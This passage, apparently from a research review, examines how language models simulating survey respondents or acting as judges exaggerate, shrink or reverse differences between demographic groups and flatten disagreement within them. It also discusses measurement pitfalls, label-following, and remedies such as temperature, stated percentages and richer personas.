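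The regression also had almost no success at ranking the groups on any one question. Its correlation with the true order was at most 0.07, and the model's own answers did no better than 0.11, although sampling error alone would have allowed more than 0.8. So the model captures reasonably well which groups resemble each other across hundreds of questions, but not precisely enough to predict how they differ on a particular question. A judge needs to predict those particular differences, because it rates one text at a time.

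Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, found a similar insensitivity in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. They asked the models how people with various characteristics would answer 16 questions from the international World Values Survey. On half of the questions, the models gave the same view whatever the characteristics. For example, they predicted that people with any of the characteristics would support a government's right to keep public areas under video surveillance.

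More capable models do better on surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between groups that were too large to be sampling noise. The models got the direction right for 79 to 83 per cent of them, compared with 77 per cent for a conventional statistical model based on demographics. In 14 to 20 per cent of cases they gave the group exactly the national figure, which counted as half right. When they moved away from that figure, they went in the right direction 87 to 88 per cent of the time. Their average error in total variation was about 0.06, slightly below the statistical model's 0.068. These models make some use of a group's identity. Getting the direction right is a fairly lenient test, though, and the tuned judges that raised their offensiveness ratings too far for Black raters would have passed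 it.

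## Differences between groups: exaggerated, shrunk and reversed

A judge can get the direction of a difference between groups right and still be badly wrong about its size. Four studies from the second half of 2026 measured the size using synthetic survey respondents rather than judges of text, and their results seem to conflict. Two found that models exaggerate differences between groups, one found that models shrink them to about a fifth of their real size, and one found both, depending on the topic. Much of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers measured differences and which ones they counted.

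### The conflicting results

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and had them answer as those people. They used ten questions from the American General Social Survey (GSS) and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries. For each question, they compared how much of the variation in answers a demographic attribute explains among real people and among simulated ones. One GSS question asks whether everyone is better off if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of the family. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in real people's answers, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent.

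These are the extreme cases. For the median combination of question and attribute, the models' figure exceeded the human one by about 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, survey and prompt, excluding one test in which 85 per cent of a small model's outputs were unusable. Chen and colleagues also measured gaps directly. They took the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was typically 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. The model also put the wrong group at the top in 50 per cent of comparisons on the American survey and 72 per cent on the international one.

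Pew Research Center found a similar problem when it built digital twins of its panel members. Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. According to Pew, earlier research had also found that AI represents Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones.

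Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found mostly the opposite error. They simulated 1,000 members of a Pew panel answering 63 questions about economic inequality, and 1,513 Americans answering 27 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) questions about national identity. They ran 11 open models on both surveys and three commercial models on the Pew questions only. They counted only pairs of groups whose real answers showed a statistically significant difference of at least five percentage points, which left about 1,300 pairs in each survey.

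The median model's simulated differences between groups were 0.21 times the real size, and the ratio for individual models ranged from about 0.01 to 0.85. Across all pairs, the open models missed 55 per cent of the differences, meaning that the simulated gap was under five points or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. About one in nine of the differences they found were reversed.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models on ten American and Canadian surveys covering topics from health and crime to politics and values. The models shrank differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. They rarely matched the surveys on which groups differ most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question.

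Chen et al. and Wang et al. describe their methods in enough detail to compare, and the methods differ in nearly every respect that might matter.

| | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Political views in the profile | Yes (American survey) | No |
| Person's earlier answers | None | Eight |
| Model's output | One answer, or stated percentages | Mostly the probability of each option |
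| Main measure | Share of variation explained | Simulated gap divided by real gap |
| Differences counted | Small and large | Real gaps of at least five points |
| Simulated people per question | About 100 | 1,000 or more |

### How the measures behave

The share of variation explained, written $\eta^2$, compares the spread of the group averages with the total spread of answers:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}.$$

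$\eta^2$, the share of variance that lies between groups, rises when groups move apart or when the members of each group become more alike. Suppose two groups of equal size have average answers of 3.0 and 3.4 on a five-point scale. Each average is 0.2 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 0.2², or 0.04. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.0, the variance within groups is 1 and $\eta^2$ is 0.04/1.04, about 4 per cent. If the standard deviation is 0.2, with the same averages, the variance within groups is also 0.04 and $\eta^2$ is 50 per cent. A model could therefore reproduce the gap between the averages perfectly and still seem to exaggerate the importance of group membership more than tenfold, only because its answers vary too little within each group.

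Real survey answers limit this effect because they are whole numbers. A group with an average of 3.4 must give a mix of answers, and the least varied mix is 60 per cent 3s and 40 per cent 4s, with a variance of 0.24. If everyone in the other group answers 3, the average variance within groups is 0.12. The variance between groups is 0.04, so $\eta^2$ is 0.04/0.16, or 25 per cent.

When answers are whole numbers, $\eta^2$ can't exceed the distance in scale points between the highest and lowest group averages. A value of 67 per cent on the bank question would therefore mean that two political groups differed by at least 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 3. Among real respondents, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13 to 24 per cent across the seven political categories. Within-group flattening probably contributed to the 67 per cent, but the model almost certainly widened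 the gap between groups too.

Chen and colleagues check their result with Cramér's V, a measure of association that treats the answers as unordered categories. V was also higher in most models than among real people, so the numbering of the answers isn't the cause. The cause could still be that models flatten the differences within each group, which usually raises V as well.

Their other measure, the gap in the share of high answers, is closer to what Wang and colleagues measured, but changes in spread affect both. Suppose the answers in the example follow bell curves, and a researcher counts everything above 3.2 as high. With a standard deviation of 1.0, 42 per cent of one group and 58 per cent of the other give high answers, a gap of 16 points. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the shares are 16 and 84 per cent, a gap of 68 points. If only answers above 4 count as high, the same drop in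 standard deviation reduces the gap from about 12 points to almost nothing. Reduced variation within groups can therefore look like an exaggerated or a reduced difference between them, depending on where the researcher sets the cutoff for a high answer.

Chance probably also inflates Chen and colleagues' figures. They calculated the human figures from full survey tables, but simulated only about 100 people per question, or about 14 for each of the seven political categories. If answers had nothing to do with political views, $\eta^2$ would still average 6/99, about 6 per cent, in a random sample of 100 people, but would be close to zero in the full table. The inflation could be much greater for countries, because about 90 simulated people per question can't include many from each of 63 countries.

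The gap between the highest and lowest groups also depends on sample size. If a perfect simulation covered seven groups, and 20 per cent of each group would give a high answer, the highest and lowest observed shares would still be 28 points apart on average with 14 people from each group. Simulated people vary less than real ones, so the effect in these data may be smaller.

Chen and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling the same 100 people, which doesn't remove this inflation. An excess of 50 or 60 percentage points is too large to be due to sample size, but sample size might account for much of the typical excess on the American survey, which is 3 to 10 points. The doubled gaps also need to be checked with more simulated people.

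Wang and colleagues count only pairs of groups that really differ by at least five points, so their measure can't detect a simulated gap between groups that actually agree. Chen and colleagues include such cases. In 28 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's comparisons on the international survey, the simulated groups differed by at least 25 points when the real ones differed by 10 or less. In one case, the real gap between people with different levels of education was under 5 points on whether the government or individuals should provide for people's needs, but the simulated gap was 74 points.

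One model could produce both results. A judge that predicted a 10-point gap between every pair of groups would exaggerate a real gap of 4 points by a factor of 2.5 and shrink a real gap of 40 points to a quarter of its size. Researchers would report flattening if they studied only large real gaps and exaggeration if they studied many small ones. Real models are not this simple, but Ratto found that they rarely reproduce which groups differ most, which suggests that the size of a predicted gap is only loosely related to the size of the real one.

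Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey average for every group. Flattening alone can't explain this. Suppose a judge gets the overall average right but multiplies every group's distance from it by a factor $k$. Its error for a group is $|k-1|$ times the true distance, while the error from using the average is the whole distance. The judge is therefore more accurate for any $k$ between 0 and 2. To do worse than the average, it must more than double the differences, reverse them, or get the overall average wrong.

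Errors in the models' overall distributions may be the main cause. In Wang and colleagues' tests, when the prompt contained earlier answers but no profile, these distributions differed from the real ones by 22 to 51 percentage points in total variation distance. Adding the profile reduced the median model's error by less than one point.

### The prompt, the form of the answer and the model

Chen and colleagues' American profiles included political views and party, and their most striking examples of exaggeration concern political views. None of the 15 facts in Wang and colleagues' profiles was political, so their results do not show whether models exaggerate partisan differences. Naming someone's politics may well produce a stronger stereotype than naming their marital status. But Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration in the international survey, where the profiles contained only age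 group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside.

The earlier answers do not explain much of the shrinkage, although a model that knows eight of a person's opinions could in principle rely less on stereotypes, which would shrink the gaps. When Wang and colleagues tested seven models without earlier answers, the models reproduced 40 per cent of the real differences on the Pew questions and 34 per cent on the ISSP ones, almost the same as the 42 and 35 per cent with eight answers. Pew's digital twins also had earlier answers and still exaggerated the differences.

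The form of the answer probably matters more. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55 per cent for one group and 45 per cent for another. If the researcher uses the probabilities, the gap is 10 points. If the model always states its likelier answer, everyone in the first group says yes, everyone in the second says no, and the gap is 100 points. The Claude models came close to always stating the likelier answer with Chen and colleagues' single-answer prompt. When the researchers ran the same American questions twice, Sonnet 4.6 changed only 1.1 per cent of its answers and Haiku 4.5 changed 2.6 per cent. According to Wang and colleagues, Pew's test also used one answer per simulated person, and they suggest that this could enlarge the small differences found in their own study.

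The two main methods in *Speak vs. Know* (2026), option probabilities and stated percentages, both avoid this collapse. Wang and colleagues used probabilities for the open models. Chen and colleagues asked for percentages in a variant of their prompt, which brought the models' overall distributions much closer to the real ones. However, the excess in $\eta^2$ remained, and for Sonnet 4.6 on the American survey its median rose from 8 to 10 percentage points.

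Wang and colleagues also asked one commercial model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to state percentages, and the gaps it gave between groups were about 0.21 times their real size. They treat this figure as a guide only to the direction of the error, but it shows that asking for percentages does not always exaggerate the gaps.

Differences between the models can't explain the conflict either, because both studies included the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It exaggerated the importance of group membership in Chen and colleagues' tests, but in Wang and colleagues' tests its gaps between groups were 0.27 times the real size on the Pew questions and 0.06 times on the ISSP questions.

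Model size has a consistent effect across the two studies, even though their conclusions seem opposed. Wang and colleagues tested five model families at two sizes each, and in every family the larger model drew larger distinctions between groups. On the Pew questions, for example, the ratio rose from 0.18 for the smaller Qwen3.5 model to 0.64 for the larger one. Chen and colleagues found that the more capable model in each family usually had the higher excess in $\eta^2$. Both results would follow if more capable models separate groups more sharply, which reduces the error where the gap was too small and increases it where the gap was already too large.

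Neither team applied the other's measure to its own simulated answers, so they can't tell how much each explanation contributes. Doing so would take little work, since both teams already have the answers.

### Swapping the profiles

When digital twins' answers differ between groups, the difference could come from the label in the prompt or from each person's earlier answers. For instance, someone's answers about savings and debt reveal a lot about their income, even if the prompt never states it. Wang and colleagues separated the two sources by giving people the wrong profiles.

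1. They kept each respondent's eight earlier answers in the prompt, along with the question to predict, and withheld the respondent's real answer to that question.
2. They replaced the respondent's 15 demographic facts with those of another respondent chosen at random. A model might then see a poor atheist's answers beneath a rich Catholic's profile.
3. They collected the model's predictions and grouped them in two ways, first by the respondents' real characteristics and then by the profiles in the prompts.
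4. For each grouping, they counted how many of the real differences between groups the predictions reproduced.

If the model relies on a person's earlier answers, the real differences should appear when the researchers group people by their real profiles. If it relies on the label, the differences should follow the swapped profiles, a pattern Wang and colleagues call label-following.

The predicted differences mostly followed the profiles in the prompts, not the respondents' own characteristics. The median model's predictions reproduced 36 per cent of the real differences on the Pew questions and 25 per cent on the ISSP ones when grouped by the profile in the prompt, but 12 per cent on both when grouped by the respondents' own characteristics. As a control, the researchers took predictions made without any profile and grouped them by the profiles assigned in the swap. These reproduced about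 1 per cent of the differences, so the regrouping does not explain the 36 and 25 per cent.

One question was whether people hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. People with household incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 percentage points more likely to hold them than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. After the swap, the gap between simulated people whose prompts gave those two income levels was 51 points in the median model. When the researchers grouped the same predictions by the respondents' real incomes, the gap was 2 points. Respondents' earlier answers had almost no influence on the income gap when the profile contradicted them.

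Relying on a label can be reasonable, because income does predict who owns stocks. To judge how much a good predictor would rely on labels, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression for each question as a reference. It used the same eight earlier answers and demographic facts that the language models saw, and it predicted each person's answer after being fitted only to other respondents' real answers.

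When the researchers gave this reference the swapped profiles, it also followed the labels, but it made more use of the other information about each respondent. Its predictions reproduced 27 per cent of the differences between groups on the Pew questions when grouped by respondents' actual characteristics, compared with 12 per cent for the median language model. On the ISSP questions, the gap was smaller, at 15 per cent compared with 12 per cent.

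With the correct profiles, the gap in performance was much larger. The reference reproduced 82 per cent of the real differences on the Pew questions, against 42 per cent for the median model and about 60 per cent for the best ones. The differences it predicted were 0.74 times their real size on those questions and 0.55 times on the ISSP ones, and it reversed none of them. The comparison favours the reference, which had learned from hundreds of real answers to the question it was predicting. A developer with a new question would not have such answers. But the result shows that the profiles and earlier answers contain enough information to predict most of the differences, and that the language models did not use it.

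Removing a label confirms how much the models depend on it. When Wang and colleagues cut the profile from 15 facts to ten, leaving out religion, the median model reproduced 13 per cent of the differences between religious groups, down from 23 per cent. The reference still reproduced half of these differences from the remaining facts and the earlier answers.

Label-following weakens a common test of synthetic respondents, which checks whether they reproduce known differences between groups. Of the differences that the models reproduced with the correct profiles on the Pew questions, 80 per cent also appeared when the researchers replaced the profiles with other people's and grouped the predictions by the replacements. On the ISSP questions, the figure was 57 per cent. A digital twin could therefore pass much of the test while using little information about the person it is supposed to imitate.

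A model judge given only a persona prompt has no earlier answers to use, so every difference it predicts between groups comes from the label. Its accuracy depends on whether the model associates the right answer with that label.

### Circumstances, attitudes and reversals

The models' associations were much better for questions about people's own circumstances, such as debts, savings and worries about bills, than for questions about attitudes, such as what the government should do and what causes inequality. When Wang and colleagues divided the Pew questions this way, the median model reproduced 76 per cent of the 474 differences in circumstances, but only 22 per cent of the 807 differences in attitudes. The reference reproduced 92 and 77 per cent, so attitudes are somewhat harder to predict, but not nearly enough to explain the models' results.

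The models often failed to reproduce differences in attitudes even when those differences were large. Among differences of at least 20 percentage points, the median model reproduced 92 per cent of those in circumstances and 34 per cent of those in attitudes. The reference reproduced 99 per cent of those in circumstances and 94 per cent of those in attitudes.

For each attribute, the table shows the percentage of real differences that the 11 open models together and the reference reproduced. The last column gives the percentage of differences in attitudes that the models reversed.

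| | Circumstances: models | Circumstances: reference | Attitudes: models | Attitudes: reference | Attitudes: reversed by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 83 | 99 | 42 | 83 | 9 |
| Education | 84 | 97 | 28 | 75 | 9 |
| Race or ethnicity | 82 | 94 | 46 | 86 | 2 |
| Marital status | 71 | 89 | 27 | 80 | 5 |
| Age | 59 | 96 | 23 | 82 | 13 |
| Religious affiliation | 58 | 78 | 18 | 77 | 9 |
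| Religious attendance | 30 | 71 | 20 | 80 | 6 |

Wang and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. They divided the questions by wording and got the idea from looking at differences by race, so the result for race can't count as independent support. The pattern is more convincing because it also appears for income, education, marital status and age. Their explanation is that savings and debts follow closely from income, age and education, whereas attitudes vary widely within every group. A model can guess that richer people own more stocks without knowing anything about the survey, but it has less basis for guessing whether Catholics or atheists are more likely to think the government should guarantee retirement income.

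Catholics in the Pew panel were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that providing adequate retirement income is *not* the federal government's responsibility, one of the larger differences in the survey. When the prompt included religion, seven of the 11 open models reversed the order, making atheists more likely than Catholics to say so.

Most models flattened a difference on a related question, which would mislead in a less obvious way. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to think the government should not make reducing economic inequality a priority. The reference predicted a gap of 17 points, but seven of the 11 models put the two groups within five points of each other. A study based on those seven would report little disagreement.

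Across both surveys, the models did worst on religion and ethnic origin. On the Pew questions, the median model's differences between religious groups were 0.63 times the real size for circumstances and 0.00 times for attitudes. About a third of the differences in attitudes by religion that the models found were reversed. On the ISSP questions, differences by ethnic origin were 0.01 times the real size, and almost half of those that the models found were reversed. For example, six models represented people of Mexican origin as less likely than people of English origin to say that American ancestry is important for being truly American, the opposite of what respondents said.

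Wang and colleagues suggest that the reversals reflect associations the models learned from text. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because the reference got the directions right from the same inputs. It would also fit Occhipinti and colleagues' finding that the Asian persona moved their judges' politeness ratings in the wrong direction.

The contrast between circumstances and attitudes doesn't resolve the conflict with Chen and colleagues' findings, and if anything sharpens it, because nearly all of their questions concern attitudes, on which Wang and colleagues found the most flattening. Ratto's results also complicate the contrast. On some questions, the models erased real differences in access to services and other lived experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. Circumstances may therefore be easy to predict only when, like savings, they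 follow from a fact in the profile.

An average score can hide these errors. When Wang and colleagues added the correct profile to the prompt for the Pew questions, seven of the 11 open models predicted the size of the gaps between groups more accurately on average, but five of those seven reversed more differences. The small Llama model's average error fell by 1.9 percentage points, but it reversed 104 more differences.

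## Disagreement within a group

A judge can identify a group's most common answer and still misrepresent the group by predicting that answer for every member. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had language models answer six questions as real participants in the World Values Survey. One question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o predicted 1 for every participant in all 11 countries with data on the question. It was right about 79 per cent of the time, its second-best result on the six questions, but it was wrong about everyone who gave another answer. In Kenya, the real average was 3.44, compared with GPT-4o's prediction of 1.

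This within-group flattening can make groups seem further apart than they are, as discussed in the previous section. It would also mislead a developer who used such a judge to find out how many members of a group disagree, because the developer would conclude that almost none do.

### How much variety models lose

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 American participants. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society or why a message is toxic. For each identity, it collected 100 responses per question from each model and from people.

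The researchers then measured how varied each set of responses was in wording, in meaning and in the number of points it covered on a five-point scale. The models' responses were less varied than people's for nearly every model, identity and measure. A hundred responses from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five points. That count is the least reliable measure, because participants placed their own responses on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models', but the measures of wording and meaning show the same pattern. For example, models answering as non-binary people often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. One real participant used both "he" and "they", a complication the models didn't mention.

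The researchers also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it, then tested whether the models' answers were more like those of these outsiders or those of real members. With six measures of similarity and four models, each question gave 24 comparisons per group. On what life is like for the group, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the figures for the same groups were 15, 27 and 32 out of 48. The six measures all use the same responses, so there is less independent evidence than these counts suggest.

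In one response, GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision and linked its opinion on immigration to being unable to see images of crowds at the border, an example of how an outsider might imagine the group's view. The researchers argue that because online text rarely identifies its author's background, a model learns about a group largely from text that mentions the group, much of it written by outsiders. They found no such pattern when the models judged toxicity or reworded text, the tasks closest to what a judge does. However, members and outsiders also differed least on those tasks, so there was little for the test to detect.

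Around the same time, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 the profiles of 7,530 participants in American election surveys and asked how warmly each would feel towards various groups, from 0 to 100. The averages were fairly close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied less than people's did. The team also used regression to estimate how these feelings depend on characteristics such as age, race and party. Of the coefficients from the simulated answers, 48 per cent differed significantly from those in the real survey, and about a third of these had the opposite sign.

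Too little variety in simulated answers can also make a small survey look adequate. The same team calculated how many people a survey would need to be almost certain of detecting a change in partisan hostility since 2012. They got 33 using the simulated answers and roughly 300 using the real ones. The simulated answers had about half the real spread, which alone cuts the required number by a factor of nearly four. They also exaggerated the change, which accounts for the rest of the error.

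Models newer than ChatGPT 3.5 also give answers that vary too little. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built digital twins with GPT-4.1 and compared them with the people they were based on. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Smith and colleagues likewise found nearly universal answers among Pew's twins.

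### Why rewarding accuracy erases a minority

Recall the group that splits 60 to 40 between two answers, A and B, and the judge that cannot tell the two camps apart. If the judge answers A with probability $q$, its expected accuracy and its total variation distance from the group are

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = |q - 0.6|.$$

If 60 per cent of a group prefers A and 40 per cent prefers B, a judge predicting members' choices becomes more accurate the more often it says A. Always saying A maximises accuracy but overstates support for A by 40 points. If the group split 51 to 49, always saying A would be less than one point more accurate than matching the split. Training that rewarded only accuracy would still favour always saying A, and the predictions would never reflect the preference of the other 49 per cent.

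In a model's initial training on text, by contrast, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. In the example, the average penalty is lowest when $q$ is 0.6 and infinite when $q$ is 1, because the model then gives zero probability to an answer that 40 per cent of people give. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that this penalty causes flattening because it rewards more likely text, and they expect the problem to persist in any model trained this way. That seems too strong, because the penalty favours probabilities that match the true share of people giving each answer. Flattening can still arise if a developer always takes the model's most likely answer, or if later training makes the model's probabilities more extreme.

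### Consensus collapse

Ziaei tested the effect of later training on 10,000 pairs of respondent and question from 12 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, gender, country, religion and how traditional and trusting the person was. The models had to predict that person's answer. Ziaei tested eleven models as released and five versions fine-tuned on answers to other questions from the same survey. For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers:

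$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{predicted}}}{\sigma_{\text{real}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the predictions are as spread out as the real answers, and 0 means the model predicts the same answer for everyone. Ten of the eleven released models scored between 0.58 and 0.87. The other, the base model Llama 3.1 70B, scored 1.22. Tulu 3, a family of models built on that base, has a separate version for each stage of training, so Ziaei could see which stages reduced the spread. In the table, "Western" means Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and "other" means Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

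| Model | Accuracy (%) | $\sigma_r$, all | $\sigma_r$, Western | $\sigma_r$, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example responses | 51.2 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained model, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

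The first stage halved the spread and opened a gap between Western countries and the others, while raising accuracy by less than one point. Part of the change could come from the prompt, which was formatted differently for the base model. Some of the base model's extra spread was error, since its predictions were further from people's answers on average than those of the next version. But its overall distributions were closer to the real ones than those of any other model tested.

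Ziaei calls the loss of spread "consensus collapse". Fine-tuning on the survey produced the most accurate model in the study but made the collapse worse, with a ratio of 0.11 for Nigeria and 0.87 for Britain. The model's accuracy is less impressive given that always choosing each country's most common answer would be right 63.2 per cent of the time, with no variety. Fine-tuning also brought the model's distributions closer to the real ones by correcting errors in the typical answer, so a developer who checked only the overall distance would see an improvement.

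The fine-tuning method explains much of this. It was a form of preference training called direct preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour one of each pair. Ziaei used each respondent's own answer as the preferred one and a different respondent's answer as the rejected one. In the 60/40 group, 60 per cent of the pairs would favour A. A setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. In theory, the training finishes when the odds of A have grown by a factor of

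$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With Ziaei's $\beta$ of 0.05, the factor is about 3,300, so a model that started with even odds would end up giving A a probability of 99.97 per cent. Real training stops well short of this, but it pushes the model towards representing a divided group as unanimous.

Another of Ziaei's methods rewarded a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, according to how many people in the same country gave the answer it chose. This encourages the model to choose the most common answer rather than match the distribution. In the 60/40 group, if A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0.67, so the model earns most by always choosing A. Its ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Training the same model to predict respondents' answers directly, with the logarithmic penalty, reduced the ratio only to 0.68. The first stage of Tulu's training used the same kind of penalty but lost far more variety,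 perhaps because its examples usually show one good response to each request.

A higher ratio does not always mean that a model represents disagreement better. Ziaei had each model give its most likely answer, so almost all the spread in its answers comes from differences between personas. Those differences explain only about a tenth of the variance in real answers, so a judge that predicted the average answer for each persona would have a ratio of about 0.31. The fine-tuned model's ratios for Western countries are about twice that, perhaps partly because it exaggerates the differences between personas. Its ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are lower than the personas would justify, so it missed even some of the variation it had the information to predict.

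*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that, across three model families and three surveys, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as it does in people's answers. The simulated answers also varied too little within each party.

### Adding randomness

A wider spread of answers is an improvement only if it brings each option's share closer to its share in the group. If the judge simulates individuals, each one should also hold reasonably stable opinions. The simplest way to widen the spread is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, but this usually fails one or both tests. If a model gives option $k$ a probability of $p_k$, a temperature of $T$ makes the new probability proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$. As $T$ rises, the options approach equal shares, whichever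 group the prompt names.

Suppose 60 per cent of a group choose 1 on a five-point scale and 40 per cent choose 2. A judge gives 1 a probability of 90 per cent and each of the other points 2.5 per cent. A temperature of 2 changes these to 60 and 10 per cent. The leading answer now has the right share, but 30 per cent of the probability is on points that nobody chose. The predicted average rises from 1.25 to 2.0, although the real average is 1.4. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) warns that this pull towards the middle of the scale can make predictions less accurate.

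Raising the temperature moderately often changes very little. When Ziaei raised the temperature of the fine-tuned Tulu model from 0 to 1, only 3.7 per cent of its predictions changed, and its ratio went from 0.50 to 0.51. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that Phi-3, a small model, still gave too little variety at high temperatures. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, where it began to write nonsense. Its wording became as varied as people's, but its meaning remained less varied.

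Instructions to be less typical have a similar weakness. Ziaei told GPT-4o to answer as one randomly drawn person who fitted the profile, instead of giving the most typical or socially acceptable answer, and raised the temperature to 1. The ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.68, but the extra variety was mostly noise, since the distance from the real distributions stayed the same and accuracy fell by six points.

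Randomness also makes simulated people inconsistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* tested higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes and added backstories on a Qwen model. With these remedies, the simulated people's answers were only 33 to 59 per cent as stable over repeated surveys as real people's. A two-round simulated survey would therefore show about twice as much change of opinion as really took place.

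Replacing a few of the model's answers with another model's works slightly better. Ziaei took 5 per cent of the answers from the original Qwen model and the rest from the fine-tuned Tulu model. The ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and the distributions moved a little closer to the real ones. For Nigeria, the ratio rose from 0.13 to only 0.36. On the question about wife-beating, the original Qwen model was right less than a fifth of the time. Mixing therefore often assigns the minority answers to the wrong people, even where it improves the overall shares.

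### Asking for the distribution

The judge can instead state percentages for the whole group. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared this method with two others, reading the model's probability for each option and having the model write out 30 answers in a row. They first told a model how often a biased coin lands heads. The percentage it stated and the share of heads in its 30 written flips were both close to that figure, but its option probabilities were far off.

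They then tested models on opinion surveys and on people's interest in 235 books. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

| | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363, better than the option probabilities of any of these models. The probabilities did badly partly because they were concentrated on one or two answers. Stated percentages did best throughout, and Meister and colleagues conclude that models contain more information about a group's opinions than they can express by simulating its members. Some of the gap between the first two columns is due to chance, because 30 draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on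 average. Half of the prompts included the group's real answers to five similar questions, so a judge with only a persona prompt would probably do worse than these figures suggest.

Percentages stated by a model can also reflect stereotypes, and they can overstate disagreement. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o for a distribution and drew one answer from it for each respondent, the predictions were closer to the real distributions than with either of the other prompts. The ratio for the question on wife-beating rose from 0 to 1.02, almost exactly the correct value of 1. But it reached 2.02 for the importance of family, on which nearly everyone agrees, and averaged 1.34 across all questions.

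Accuracy also fell by 12 points, which Ziaei considers a drawback of the method. Part of that loss is unavoidable, as the 60/40 example shows. Stated percentages are the most promising of these remedies for a developer who wants to know how opinion divides, but they do not provide a set of consistent individuals. If a developer draws each answer separately, one simulated person could strongly support a policy on one question and oppose it on the next.

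### More varied personas

Giving a model different personas can vary its answers without adding randomness, but only some of the differences match those between real people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This often made the models' responses more like those of real Black participants, though still not a full match, and it helped less for White people. They also tested personas based on star signs, personality types and invented life details. The invented details usually produced the widest range of responses, but they did not compare these responses with people's, so the range is not evidence that the models captured real disagreement.

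The evidence for personas based on real people is better. Peng and colleagues compared twins given only 14 demographic facts about a person with twins given the person's answers to 500 questions. The fuller profiles made the twins' answers more varied and more strongly correlated with the real people's, so at least some of the added variety reflected real differences between people. On a measure of people's sense of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56. The best results overall came at a temperature of 0. But the twins still varied less than the people did, and the fuller profiles did not bring their average answers closer to the real ones.

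Few developers have 500 answers from each person. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* proposes giving simulated people stable differences without using any individual's answers. Their responses are then adjusted to match published survey results for the whole population and for each party. The adjustment still requires a survey of real people on the question, with results broken down by party.

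## People who belong to several groups at once

Simulating people's views is most tempting when they belong to several groups at once, because surveys include few such people. A Pew survey round has about thirty Black Republicans, so an estimate of the share who hold some view can be off by 18 percentage points in either direction through chance alone. Developers already build judges for such groups. *Whose View of Safety?*, a 2025 dataset of ratings of AI-generated images, comes with a separately prompted judge for each of 30 combinations, such as Asian women of Generation X.

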